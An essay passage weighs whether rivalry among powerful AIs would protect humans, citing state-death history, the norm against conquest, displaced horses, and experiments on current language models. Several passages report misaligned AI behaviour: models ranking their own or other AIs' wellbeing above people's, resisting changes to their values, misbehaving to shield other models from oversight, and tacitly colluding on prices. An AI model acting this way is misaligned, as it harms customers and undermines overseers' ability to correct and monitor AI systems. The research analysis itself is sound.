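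Cases like these cannot show what usually happens, because historians remember the dramatic ones. Tanisha Fazal's *State Death in the International System* (2004) uses records of states since 1816 to estimate statistically what made them more or less likely to die.

Fazal's 2022 essay *The Return of Conquest?* counts a state as dead when it formally loses control of its foreign policy to another state. State death in this sense is close to disempowerment, and it is little evidence of whether the people survive or prosper. Between 1816 and 1945, a state disappeared every three years on average, although the world had only about a third as many states as today. About a quarter of all states died violently at some point.

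If there were about 65 states at a time, one death every three years means that each state faced an average risk of about 0.5 per cent a year, or roughly one chance in five over fifty years. Buffer states, which lie between two rivals, were significantly more likely to die than others, even after Fazal accounted for differences in power and alliances.

Fazal argues that rivals take over buffer states because each fears the other will do so first and become stronger. Both might prefer to leave the buffer alone, but neither can credibly promise to. Among states in similar positions, strong ones were not much safer than weak ones.

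This counts against the simplest version of the hope, that rivalry by itself protects whoever lives between the rivals. If humans held land, power stations or computers that would help one AI against another, each AI might seize these assets just to keep them from its competitor. But Fazal compares buffer states with states that were not buffers. For judging whether humans would be safer among several powerful AIs than under one, a closer comparison would be between buffer states and states with a single powerful neighbour.

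Lemke (2025), in *How States Die*, tested Fazal's findings on a wider group that includes what Lemke calls territorial contenders, which control land without other countries recognising them as states. Gleditsch's review of the book gives Somaliland as an example. The chapter *Political Geography and the Survival of States* (2025) finds strong support for the claim that buffers are more likely to die. It finds no support for the idea that disputes over territory explain both why a contender is a buffer and why it dies. Buffers also lose more wars, which partly explains why they die more often.

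Diplomatic recognition seems to have protected states more than trade did. African and Asian states that had only commercial treaties with Britain or France were more likely to lose their independence than Latin American and Middle Eastern states that hosted their consulates and embassies. Britain signed treaties with Indian states such as Punjab and Sindh, which many Indian leaders took as recognition, but it never set up diplomatic missions there and later conquered them. The European powers shared an idea of what counted as a proper state, and a people they excluded could trade with them for decades and still have no claim that the other powers felt obliged to respect. AIs might draw a similar line between themselves and humans.

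About half of the states eliminated by force since 1816 were later restored. Fazal finds that nationalist resistance is an important predictor of restoration, since conquerors often struggle to govern people who refuse to accept them.

### Why conquest became rare

After 1945, violent state death almost stopped. Fazal attributes this mainly to a norm against conquest, a shared standard that states should not take each other's territory by force. In *Might Unmakes Right*, Hathaway and Shapiro (2025) trace the norm to the Kellogg-Briand Pact of 1928 and the later Charter of the United Nations. The United States backed the norm because it wanted a stable world after the war, and many newly independent states wrote it into their regional organisations. When Iraq tried to annex Kuwait in 1990, an American-led coalition drove it out.

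Some governments accepted this norm because they had no wish for more land, some because they feared punishment, and others because they believed that disputes over territory caused wars that would hurt everyone. Since kindness was not the main motive, the norm is the best real example of the kind of law that Hanson hopes for. Kuwait got its land back even though it could not have defended itself. However, it also had a great deal of oil, which gave other countries another reason to help.

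The norm protected states, however, and not always the people in them. Mobutu Sese Seko, the dictator of Zaire, did not need a strong army to defend his borders, so he could concentrate on enriching himself. A great power could also dominate a country without annexing it. The Soviet Union invaded Hungary in 1956 and installed a friendlier government but took no land. A rule among AIs that kept human property formally in human hands could likewise leave humans open to domination.

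Other changes after 1945 may explain part of the decline. Nuclear weapons made war between great powers far more dangerous, and growing trade let countries buy resources they might once have fought for. *The Evolution of Territorial Conquest After 1945* (Altman 2020) argues that conquest changed because war declined, and that the norm against conquest did much less than people think. Attempts to take whole countries became rare, but attempts to take small pieces remained common. The attackers often chose places with few people and no garrison, and hoped to keep them without a war. According to a summary by New Books Network, Altman's 2026 book finds the same pattern across 175 attempts at conquest between 1918 and 2024.

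Lemke's results also weaken the case for the norm against conquest. *The Norm Against Conquest and the Survival of States* (2025), another chapter of the book, studies only the developing world, where deaths became less common after 1945 among the unrecognised contenders but not among recognised states, which the norm should protect.

The disagreement matters for humans living among AIs. If a norm was the main protection for weaker peoples, a rule could protect a party that is too weak to fight. If the main protection was fear of a large war, weak parties are safe only from seizures big enough to start one. The small seizures Altman describes resemble A taking a little farmland, which gives B and C no reason to respond. The data don't rule out a mixture of the two explanations, and the norm might itself have helped make war less common.

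### What recent events have done to the norm

Russia's invasion of Ukraine in 2022 was the first attempt in more than thirty years to conquer a whole recognised country. A large majority of United Nations members rejected Russia's annexations, but Novaya Gazeta Europe's *Legitimate land grabs* (2025) reports that the outrage weakened over time. Many governments accused the United States of double standards because it had invaded Iraq in 2003.

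When Russia took Crimea in 2014, other countries protested but did little to reverse it. They responded much more strongly when Russia tried to take all of Ukraine. In the 2025 essay *Conquest Is Back*, Fazal therefore thinks that small seizures may damage the norm against conquest more than large ones, since each can go largely unpunished.

The pattern of support for Ukraine suggests that a victim of attack can get help, but mostly from countries that fear being next. Europeans, who have reason to worry that Russia might attack them too, have generally supported Ukraine and imposed heavy sanctions on Russia. Many countries farther away have kept normal relations with Russia. AIs that did not see themselves as being in the same position as humans would be more like those distant countries.

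By late 2026 the norm was under greater threat. *Trump, Putin and Xi meet without Ukraine in Shenzhen* (2026), from the small news site YAC News, reported that an American draft agreement would recognise Russian control of eastern Ukraine, and that Russia had listed 25,000 homes in the captured city of Mariupol for seizure. In *Chasing Yalta*, Fried (2026) warned that Russia had apparently won an American agreement that might bring back spheres of influence, in which great powers dominate their smaller neighbours. On 2 December, according to DonPress (2026), the UN Secretary-General insisted that any peace agreement must preserve Ukraine's territorial integrity.

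The matter remained unsettled in early December 2026. Fazal had warned that a deal between the United States and Russia that excluded Ukraine could make the division of its territory look legitimate, with the approval of one of the historic champions of the norm against conquest. States still feel obliged to justify their seizures, which suggests that the norm retains some force. Russia, for example, claimed that Ukraine was not a real state. But that claim also shows that a rule can stay in force while powerful states redefine whom it covers.

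Ukraine has survived partly by making itself very hard to conquer. Foreign weapons helped, but they would have been little use if Ukrainians had not been willing and able to fight.

### Horses after the tractor

Poles and Ethiopians could still work and fight, but the objection is mainly about humans once they are no longer useful. A better-known example of that is what happened to working horses, to which the economist Wassily Leontief compared human workers in the early 1980s.

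The next table gives approximate numbers for American farms, in millions.

| Year | Horses and mules | Tractors |
|---|---|---|
| 1920 | 25 | 0.2 |
| 1930 | 19 | 0.9 |
| 1940 | 14 | 1.6 |
| 1950 | 8 | 3.4 |
| 1960 | 3 | 4.7 |

The number of horses and mules on farms fell by nearly 90 per cent in forty years. Cars and lorries also replaced horses in the cities. Americans had about 9 million registered motor vehicles in 1920 and about 27 million in 1930.

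Nobody planned to get rid of horses. Each farmer compared the price of a tractor with the cost of keeping a team. Feed for horses and mules took up roughly a quarter of American cropland in the 1910s, so replacing them freed that land for food farmers could sell. The economic historian Gregory Clark points out that there was always a wage at which every horse could have kept its job, but it was too low to pay for the horse's feed. Owners sent many horses to slaughter, some for pet food, and bred fewer to replace them.

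Millions of farmers competed with each other, so this was about as far from a singleton as an economy can get. Competition helped keep horses in demand while they were useful. Once tractors became cheaper, the same competition pushed farmers to give up their horses sooner, because a farmer who kept them out of affection had higher costs than the neighbours.

But horses did not die out. The United States now has between six and seven million, more than twice the number on farms in 1960, although the two figures cover slightly different groups of animals. People keep most of them for riding, racing, showing and company. They survive mainly because humans like them, and humans decide how many exist and how they live.

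### Where the comparisons break down

Humans can own land, sign contracts, go to court and see what a new technology would mean for them, none of which horses could do when tractors replaced them. A horse that owned shares in a tractor company could have lived on the dividends long after farmers stopped hiring it. Humans own nearly all the world's capital, so they start from a far better position than horses did, provided that somebody still upholds their property rights when they can't do so themselves.

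The comparison with conquered peoples is also too optimistic in some ways, because most conquerors needed the people they ruled. Britain governed India with Indian clerks, taxpayers and soldiers, and more than two million Indians served in the British Indian Army during the Second World War. When enough Indians stopped cooperating, British rule became too difficult to sustain. Intermarriage and shared religion also created ties between rulers and ruled, and some people in the ruling countries campaigned for people they had never met. An AI that needed no human work would not depend on human cooperation, and the sympathy some humans felt for conquered peoples gives little reason to expect AIs to sympathize with humans.

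Colonies where settlers wanted land more than labour are a closer match. In much of North America and Australia, settlers pushed the original inhabitants off their land and did most of the work themselves or brought in others to do it. The 1900 census counted fewer than 250,000 Native Americans in the United States, where millions had once lived. Disease caused much of that decline, and AIs would not necessarily bring anything similar. But the displaced people could not win back their land by refusing to work, because the settlers depended little on their labour.

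Humans also have an advantage that none of these peoples had, because they are building the AIs, deciding what the AIs may own and writing the rules under which they will first operate. Poland did not build Prussia, write its laws or choose Frederick's character. The historical cases are therefore much better evidence about what could happen if humans lose that control than about whether they will lose it.

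The gap in ability could be far larger this time. Siam's ministers could learn French, read European newspapers and work out what Britain wanted. Humans might not be able to do the same with AIs that think much faster than they do.

History is also unclear on whether the weak do better among several powers than under one. The Iroquois did worse once Britain had no rival in North America. But before 1772, Russia dominated Poland largely on its own, and it had less reason to break up a country it already controlled. Poland lost a third of its territory that year because Prussia and Austria demanded gains equal to Russia's.

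## Experiments and field data on present AI systems

No study has yet observed a balance of power among autonomous AI systems. Today's systems work for people and companies, and none has property or force of its own to deter the others with. Experiments can still test individual premises of the objection, such as whether AIs side with other AIs and whether rivalry between AIs helps people who aren't part of it. Many of these experiments used models now far behind the best ones, so their exact numbers matter less than patterns that have held across model generations.

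### Whether models prefer text by models

The objection requires only that AIs be indifferent to humans. Humans would be even worse off if AIs favoured each other, and one experiment suggests that language models already do something like this.

Laurito, Davis and colleagues (2025), in *AI–AI bias*, collected human-written descriptions of 109 products, 100 scientific papers and 250 films. Five language models wrote descriptions of the same items. For the products, the models worked from a list of features that GPT-4 had extracted from the human advertisement, so that both versions described the same goods. Each model then received pairs of descriptions, one by a human and one by a model, and chose which item to recommend. The instructions did not identify the writers.

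The models might have preferred the model-written descriptions because they were better. To check, Laurito and colleagues asked 13 research assistants to make the same kind of choice, also without knowing whether a person or a model had written each description. The table shows how often people and models chose the item that a model had described.

| Items | Model that wrote the description | Chosen by people | Chosen by models |
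|---|---|---|---|
| Products | GPT-4 | 36 per cent | 89 per cent |
| Products | GPT-3.5 | 29 per cent | 66 per cent |
| Papers | GPT-4 | 61 per cent | 78 per cent |
| Papers | GPT-3.5 | 49 per cent | 60 per cent |
| Films | GPT-4 | 58 per cent | 70 per cent |
| Films | GPT-3.5 | 57 per cent | 56 per cent |

The gap was very large for products, smaller for papers, and absent for GPT-3.5's film summaries. Only six assistants judged each type of item, and none of them was buying anything. The comparison also assumes that people can spot any difference in quality that a model can, which may not be true for scientific abstracts.

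Many of the models also tended to choose whichever description came first. Llama 3.1, for example, chose the first of two product descriptions 73 per cent of the time. Laurito and colleagues showed every pair in both orders, so this tendency could not favour either author. But it pulls the results towards 50 per cent, so the models' real preference may be stronger than the table shows.

If each model favoured only its own writing, models from rival companies would have conflicting preferences, and humans would have less to fear. Žatuchin (2026), in *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text*, tested this by reanalysing 21,828 of the choices. After allowing for how appealing each model's text was and how readily each model chose model-written text, Žatuchin found that models chose their own text only 1.9 percentage points more often than expected, with a margin of error from minus 0.8 to plus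 4.6. A preference of 5 points would almost certainly have shown up. The shared preference for model-written text was far bigger, since every model chose GPT-4's product descriptions between 77 and 95 per cent of the time.

Models from several companies therefore drew the same distinction without communicating. It resembles the distinction between humans and machines that Grace worried about, but it separates styles of writing, and a person can change an advertisement's style by asking a model to rewrite it. Žatuchin also cites evidence that models give higher marks to text they find predictable, whoever wrote it. The preference may come from familiarity, and it gives little reason to think that one model would side with another in a dispute.

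Laurito and colleagues still expect the preference to do harm. If companies use models to screen job applications or offers from suppliers, people will have to pay for a good writing model or lose out. People could not buy a comparable model if companies reserved their best ones for their own AI agents. Those agents might then trade mostly with each other.

### What models choose when lives are at stake

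A preference for machine-written advertisements reveals little about how a model would weigh people's interests against those of AIs. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) studied that question more directly. They made 23 models choose between pairs of possible outcomes from a set of 500, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the right to own property. The team then used thousands of these choices to calculate a score for each outcome.

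They then varied the quantities. If a model is indifferent between saving ten people in one country and one person in another, its exchange rate between those lives is ten to one. The choices of GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in 2024, implied an exchange rate of roughly ten American lives to one Japanese life. They also ranked its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American, and the wellbeing of other AIs above that of certain people. Mazeika and colleagues note that the same model may deny such preferences when asked directly.

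More capable models also gave more similar answers, probably because companies train them on much of the same text. This weakens the case for having many AIs, which depends on each one's alignment being independent of the others'. More capable models were also more opposed to changes in their own values. On the other hand, most of them were more strongly opposed to AIs gaining power by force.

In these tests a model only answers "A" or "B", and its answer affects no one. Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, doubt that such answers reveal fixed values. They asked five models to choose among 50 outcomes in five settings. In one setting the model received only the question, and in the other four it had to make the choice while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script.

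The broad order of the outcomes hardly changed, but 61 per cent of the outcomes changed rank between at least two settings. Choices about human life and the model's own survival were among the least stable. For a typical pair of outcomes, the ratio between their scores was about 2.5 times as large in one setting as in another. In the school essay, for six of seven world regions, Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranked preventing changes to an AI's values above preventing one death. It did so for two regions in the video script and for none in the other three settings.

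GPT-4o was not one of the five models, so this does not directly overturn the finding about its own wellbeing, but it does make any single exchange rate hard to trust. The instability might arise because a model's preferences really change with the task, or because the model gives the answer it predicts a Reddit reader or a teacher would want to hear. Trhlik and colleagues do not try to separate these explanations.

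Inconsistent concern for humans may be nearly as bad for them as none. An AI that protected people in one kind of task but not in another would be an unreliable ally, and a rival could try to create the conditions in which it stopped protecting them. Still, today's models consistently rank saving a life above receiving money across the settings, which is evidence against the view that AIs give humans no weight.

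More recently, *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* reported that every model tested, including models from several rival companies, sometimes misbehaved to protect another model, although nobody had given it that goal. If this tendency lasted, it would be a serious problem for any plan that relies on AIs to monitor other AIs.

### Rival sellers and their customers

Markets offer a simple way to test whether rivalry between AI systems protects third parties. The rivals are sellers, and the third parties are customers, who gain when sellers undercut each other. If each seller avoids cutting its prices because of how the other would respond, customers pay more.

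In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) had two copies of GPT-4 set prices for two competing firms. In each of 300 periods, each copy received a record of both firms' prices and its own firm's sales and profits, wrote notes for its next turn, and set a price. The copies could not communicate with each other. The researchers told each copy to seek the highest long-run profit, but did not mention cooperation or say that the competitor was also a machine.

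Fish and colleagues ran this market 21 times with each of two sets of instructions. In the first, they warned against undermining profit, and in the second, they encouraged bold experiments and pointed out that lower prices usually sell more units. Prices ended up above the competitive level under both sets, and under the first, the firms made nearly as much profit as a monopolist would have.

The competitive level here is the price at which neither firm could earn more in the current period by changing its own price. If each unit costs 1 to make, this price is about 1.47 under the experiment's demand formula, and a single owner of both firms would charge about 1.92. The next table compares these two prices with the average prices over the last 50 periods.

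| Who sets the price | Average price |
|---|---|
| Competitive firms | 1.47 |
| GPT-4, reminded that lower prices sell more | 1.69 |
| GPT-4, given the same reminder and told to prefer early profits | 1.69 |
| GPT-5.2, warned against undermining profit | 1.79 |
| A monopolist | 1.92 |

Fish and colleagues added runs with GPT-5.2 in 2026, two years after the first experiments. The newer model still set prices about 70 per cent of the way from the competitive level to the monopoly level, so two years of progress had not made the models compete much harder.

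The notes the models wrote help explain this. In some, the models warned against starting a price war. To test whether such notes affected prices, Fish and colleagues rewound the experiment and replaced a model's notes with a sentence about avoiding price wars. The next price the model set was substantially higher. The sellers also punished price cuts. When one cut its price, the other tended to cut too, and the response faded over several periods.

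This is much the same kind of deterrence as in a balance of power. Each seller avoids cutting into the other's profits because it would suffer from the retaliation, and the arrangement does not protect customers. But customers gain whenever deterrence between sellers breaks down, while a war between AIs could badly hurt the humans living among them.

### More sellers and different kinds of sellers

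Deterrence becomes harder to maintain as the number of sellers grows. Suppose several firms sell identical goods and share the market equally at the monopoly price. A firm that slightly undercuts the others takes the whole market for one period, after which a price war reduces everyone's profits to zero. Undercutting doubles the firm's profit for that period if there are two firms, and multiplies it by five if there are five. Keeping the price high therefore pays only if firms value profit next period at least 50 per cent as much as profit now when there are two of them, and at least 80 per cent as much when there are five.

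*On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) tested this with language models that were told how much to value future profits. The table shows how far patient sellers raised prices above the competitive level.

| Number of patient sellers | Price above the competitive level |
|---|---|
| 2 | 22 per cent |
| 3 | 36 per cent |
| 4 | 11 per cent |
| 5 | 3 per cent |

Three sellers did even better than two, which the simple theory does not predict, but the advantage had almost disappeared with five. This supports Grace's view that a large group is harder to turn against outsiders than a small one. But these sellers could observe each other only through the market. AIs that could sign binding contracts or read each other's code might keep prices high in a much larger group.

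Differences between the sellers helped customers too. When a patient seller faced an impatient one, prices were only 10 per cent above the competitive level. When one seller had more data than the other, they were 7 per cent above it. A language model and an older kind of pricing program, which learns by trial and error, did not coordinate at all, because the older program could not interpret the language model's attempts to cooperate. But a difference in size alone had little effect. Two patient language models, one with more than twice as many parameters as the other, still kept prices 21 per cent above the competitive level.

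These results suggest that differences among AIs would protect others only if the AIs differed in how they learn or what they want. A world with many AIs from similar training might lack that variety.

Even real variety does not always help. Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026), in *How language model agents reshape price competition*, studied a more competitive market, in which two firms sell identical goods and the cheaper one gets every customer. Most older pricing programs end up charging little more than cost in this market, though this can take millions of periods. Some language models kept prices higher, but whether they did depended on how they received information and set prices.

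In one design, the model received the full record of both firms' prices and chose a single price each period. When both sellers used this design, they kept prices high. In another design, the model received only a summary of past results and, every 25 periods, set the probability of charging each possible price. When both sellers used that design, their prices drifted towards the competitive price. In some mixed pairs, one seller kept its price high and the other stayed just below it, so both could charge more than cost although they had never agreed to do so.

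Bichler and colleagues conclude that competition authorities cannot judge a pricing agent from its model and instructions alone. They also need to know how the firm has deployed it. Judging whether rivalry among AIs will protect humans poses the same difficulty on a larger scale, because small design choices could determine whether the AIs compete or tacitly agree not to.

### Petrol stations in Germany

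Pricing software became widely available to German petrol stations in 2017, which allowed economists to study its effect on a real market. No register recorded which stations used it, so Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, looked for stations whose pricing had changed abruptly, for example those that began to adjust prices much more often. Most of these changes came around the time the software spread.

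A station might adopt the software in response to a change in local competition that would have altered its profits anyway, so a simple comparison of stations with and without the software could mislead. Assad and colleagues therefore used decisions made at each petrol brand's headquarters. When a brand adopts the software across the country, a particular station becomes more likely to adopt it, for reasons that have little to do with local competition.

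In a 2020 working paper, Assad and coauthors reported that adopting the software raised profit margins by 9 per cent on average, but only where a station had competitors. In places with exactly two stations, margins did not change when one station adopted it, but rose by 28 per cent when both did.

If a station normally earned 8 cents on each litre, a 28 per cent rise would add about 2 cents, or roughly 90 cents on a 40-litre tank. That is little for one driver but a large gain for the industry. The pattern also makes it unlikely that the software simply helped each station run its business better, because stations with no competitor and stations that adopted alone should then have gained too.

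This may not have required the stations to communicate. *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (Clark and Ershov, 2023) also discusses the possibility that companies coordinate through a shared software supplier. Rival AIs from one developer could coordinate through that developer in a similar way.

The petrol stations are only a partial analogy for a balance of power among AIs. The gain went to the stations' human owners, so one group of people became richer at the expense of another, and humans as a whole lost little. The owners could also have switched the software off. Customers had some protection from Germany's competition authority, which can investigate the stations and answers to a human government. In the case the objection describes, AIs would keep the gains, and no stronger party would be left to step in.

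The petrol stations do show that two rivals can leave outsiders worse off by holding back than by competing openly, even if neither wishes them harm.

### When a weaker agent does the bargaining

LeCun expects each person to have an AI that acts for them, which might let people take part in these contests. How well that works depends partly on whether a weaker agent can compete with a stronger one.

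In *Magentic Marketplace* (2025), Microsoft researchers built a simulated market to test AI agents that buy and sell. Agents running on different models varied in how well they handled cluttered search results and how easily they could be manipulated, and these differences grew as the market became more complex. No real person lost anything in the experiment, but the results are a warning about real economies, which are far more complicated than the simulation.

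In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), AI agents traded real belongings for 69 of the company's employees. In December 2025, the employees told Anthropic's model Claude what they wanted to sell and buy, and each received a budget of $100. The agents then did all the bargaining without consulting the employees. In the market whose deals the employees honoured, the agents made 186 deals for goods such as a snowboard and a bag of ping-pong balls, worth just over $4,000 in total.

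Anthropic ran four versions of the market in parallel. In two, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's most capable model. In the other two, each person had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller and weaker model. Employees did not know about this difference.

People represented by the stronger agent, Opus, completed about two more deals on average than people represented by Haiku. For the same item, an Opus seller got $2.68 more than a Haiku seller, and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less than a Haiku buyer. Each difference was 12 or 13 per cent of the average price, which was about $20. In one case, the same broken folding bicycle sold to the same buyer for $65 when Opus represented the seller and for $38 when Haiku did.

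The people who got the worse deals did not seem to notice. On a scale where 4 meant fair to both sides, they rated deals by Haiku at 4.06 and deals by Opus at 4.05. Of the 28 people who had each model once in the mixed markets, 17 preferred their results with Opus and 11 preferred their results with Haiku. If people had no preference, a split at least that uneven would occur about a third of the time.

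People also could not make up for a weak agent by giving it tougher instructions. Employees who told their agents to bargain hard did not sell significantly more items, and their prices were not significantly better once Anthropic controlled for their higher asking prices.

These results are most relevant to a slow, lawful transfer of power. If a person loses 12 per cent on every deal but believes the deals are fair, nobody complains, and no court or rival AI has a breach to punish. Over many years, such losses could move much property from people with weak agents to whoever controls the strong ones. Markets might limit the damage if people could easily compare prices or change agents, but the employees could do neither.

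The experiment was a small pilot in which volunteers from one company traded with colleagues. Both models came from that company, and both worked for humans, so every dollar one person lost went to another person. An agent dealing with strangers for profit would have stronger reasons to exploit a weak opponent. The gap between Opus and Haiku was also modest compared with the one that might one day separate the strongest AIs from any agent ordinary people could afford.

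### How much AIs still depend on human work

In the bargaining models, people's leverage depends largely on how much AIs rely on human work. The available figures measure only parts of that reliance, and the most detailed ones come from AI research itself.

Claude was writing about 80 per cent of Anthropic's code by June 2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. A securities filing later put the figure for September at over 90 per cent. To test Claude's judgement as well as its coding, Anthropic examined whether it could choose a better next step than the human researcher had chosen at difficult points in real research sessions. Claude scored 51 per cent in November 2025 and 64 per cent in April 2026.

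AIs can also work for longer without help. In March 2024, Claude 3 Opus could manage tasks that take a person about four minutes. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* cites a test by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, in which Claude Mythos Preview could handle at least 16 hours of work. That is at least a 240-fold increase in little more than two years.

In September 2026 Anthropic published an estimate that Claude had led 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1 per cent in February. Humans still supervised the work that Claude led. The estimate relied on ratings by Anthropic's own models, which may overrate work done by similar models. It also covers only one company, which has unusually good access to its own AI.

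The share of research that an AI leads doesn't measure how close it is to doing without humans. If an AI led a quarter of the research and people stopped doing the rest, progress might nearly stop, because the remaining work could include steps that everything else depends on. Human leverage could therefore stay high until late in the process, then fall quickly as AIs took over the last few essential tasks.

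Even an AI that could do all the research would need chips, electricity and buildings, and people do much of the physical work of supplying these. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's most advanced chips, employed more than 80,000 people at the end of 2024. ASML, the Dutch company that builds the machines for printing such chips, employed more than 40,000. Many of these workers are hard to replace even with other people. In 2023 TSMC delayed its first factory in Arizona because it could not find enough skilled workers to install the equipment, and it sent technicians from Taiwan to help.

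Electricity supply and construction also depend on human workers. In the United States, more than 100,000 people install and repair power lines, and more than 700,000 work as electricians. A new data centre needs both, as well as people to lay foundations, fit cooling systems and replace broken parts.

AI systems will probably depend on people to maintain their power supply for longer than they depend on human programmers. A company can copy a better model onto thousands of computers within hours, but a robot that could replace an electrician has to be built in a factory, and people would have to build and run the first such factories. AI could shorten the wait by designing better robots, but the figures from Anthropic still provide little evidence of how soon machines could maintain their own power supply.

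The workers' leverage would also vary by industry. If chip factories stopped, existing chips would keep running for years, so chip workers could hold back an AI's growth without threatening its survival. Without repairs, a power grid would begin to fail much sooner. In either case, the workers would have to refuse together and know what they were refusing to support. If an AI paid them well through an ordinary company, they might never have a reason to refuse.
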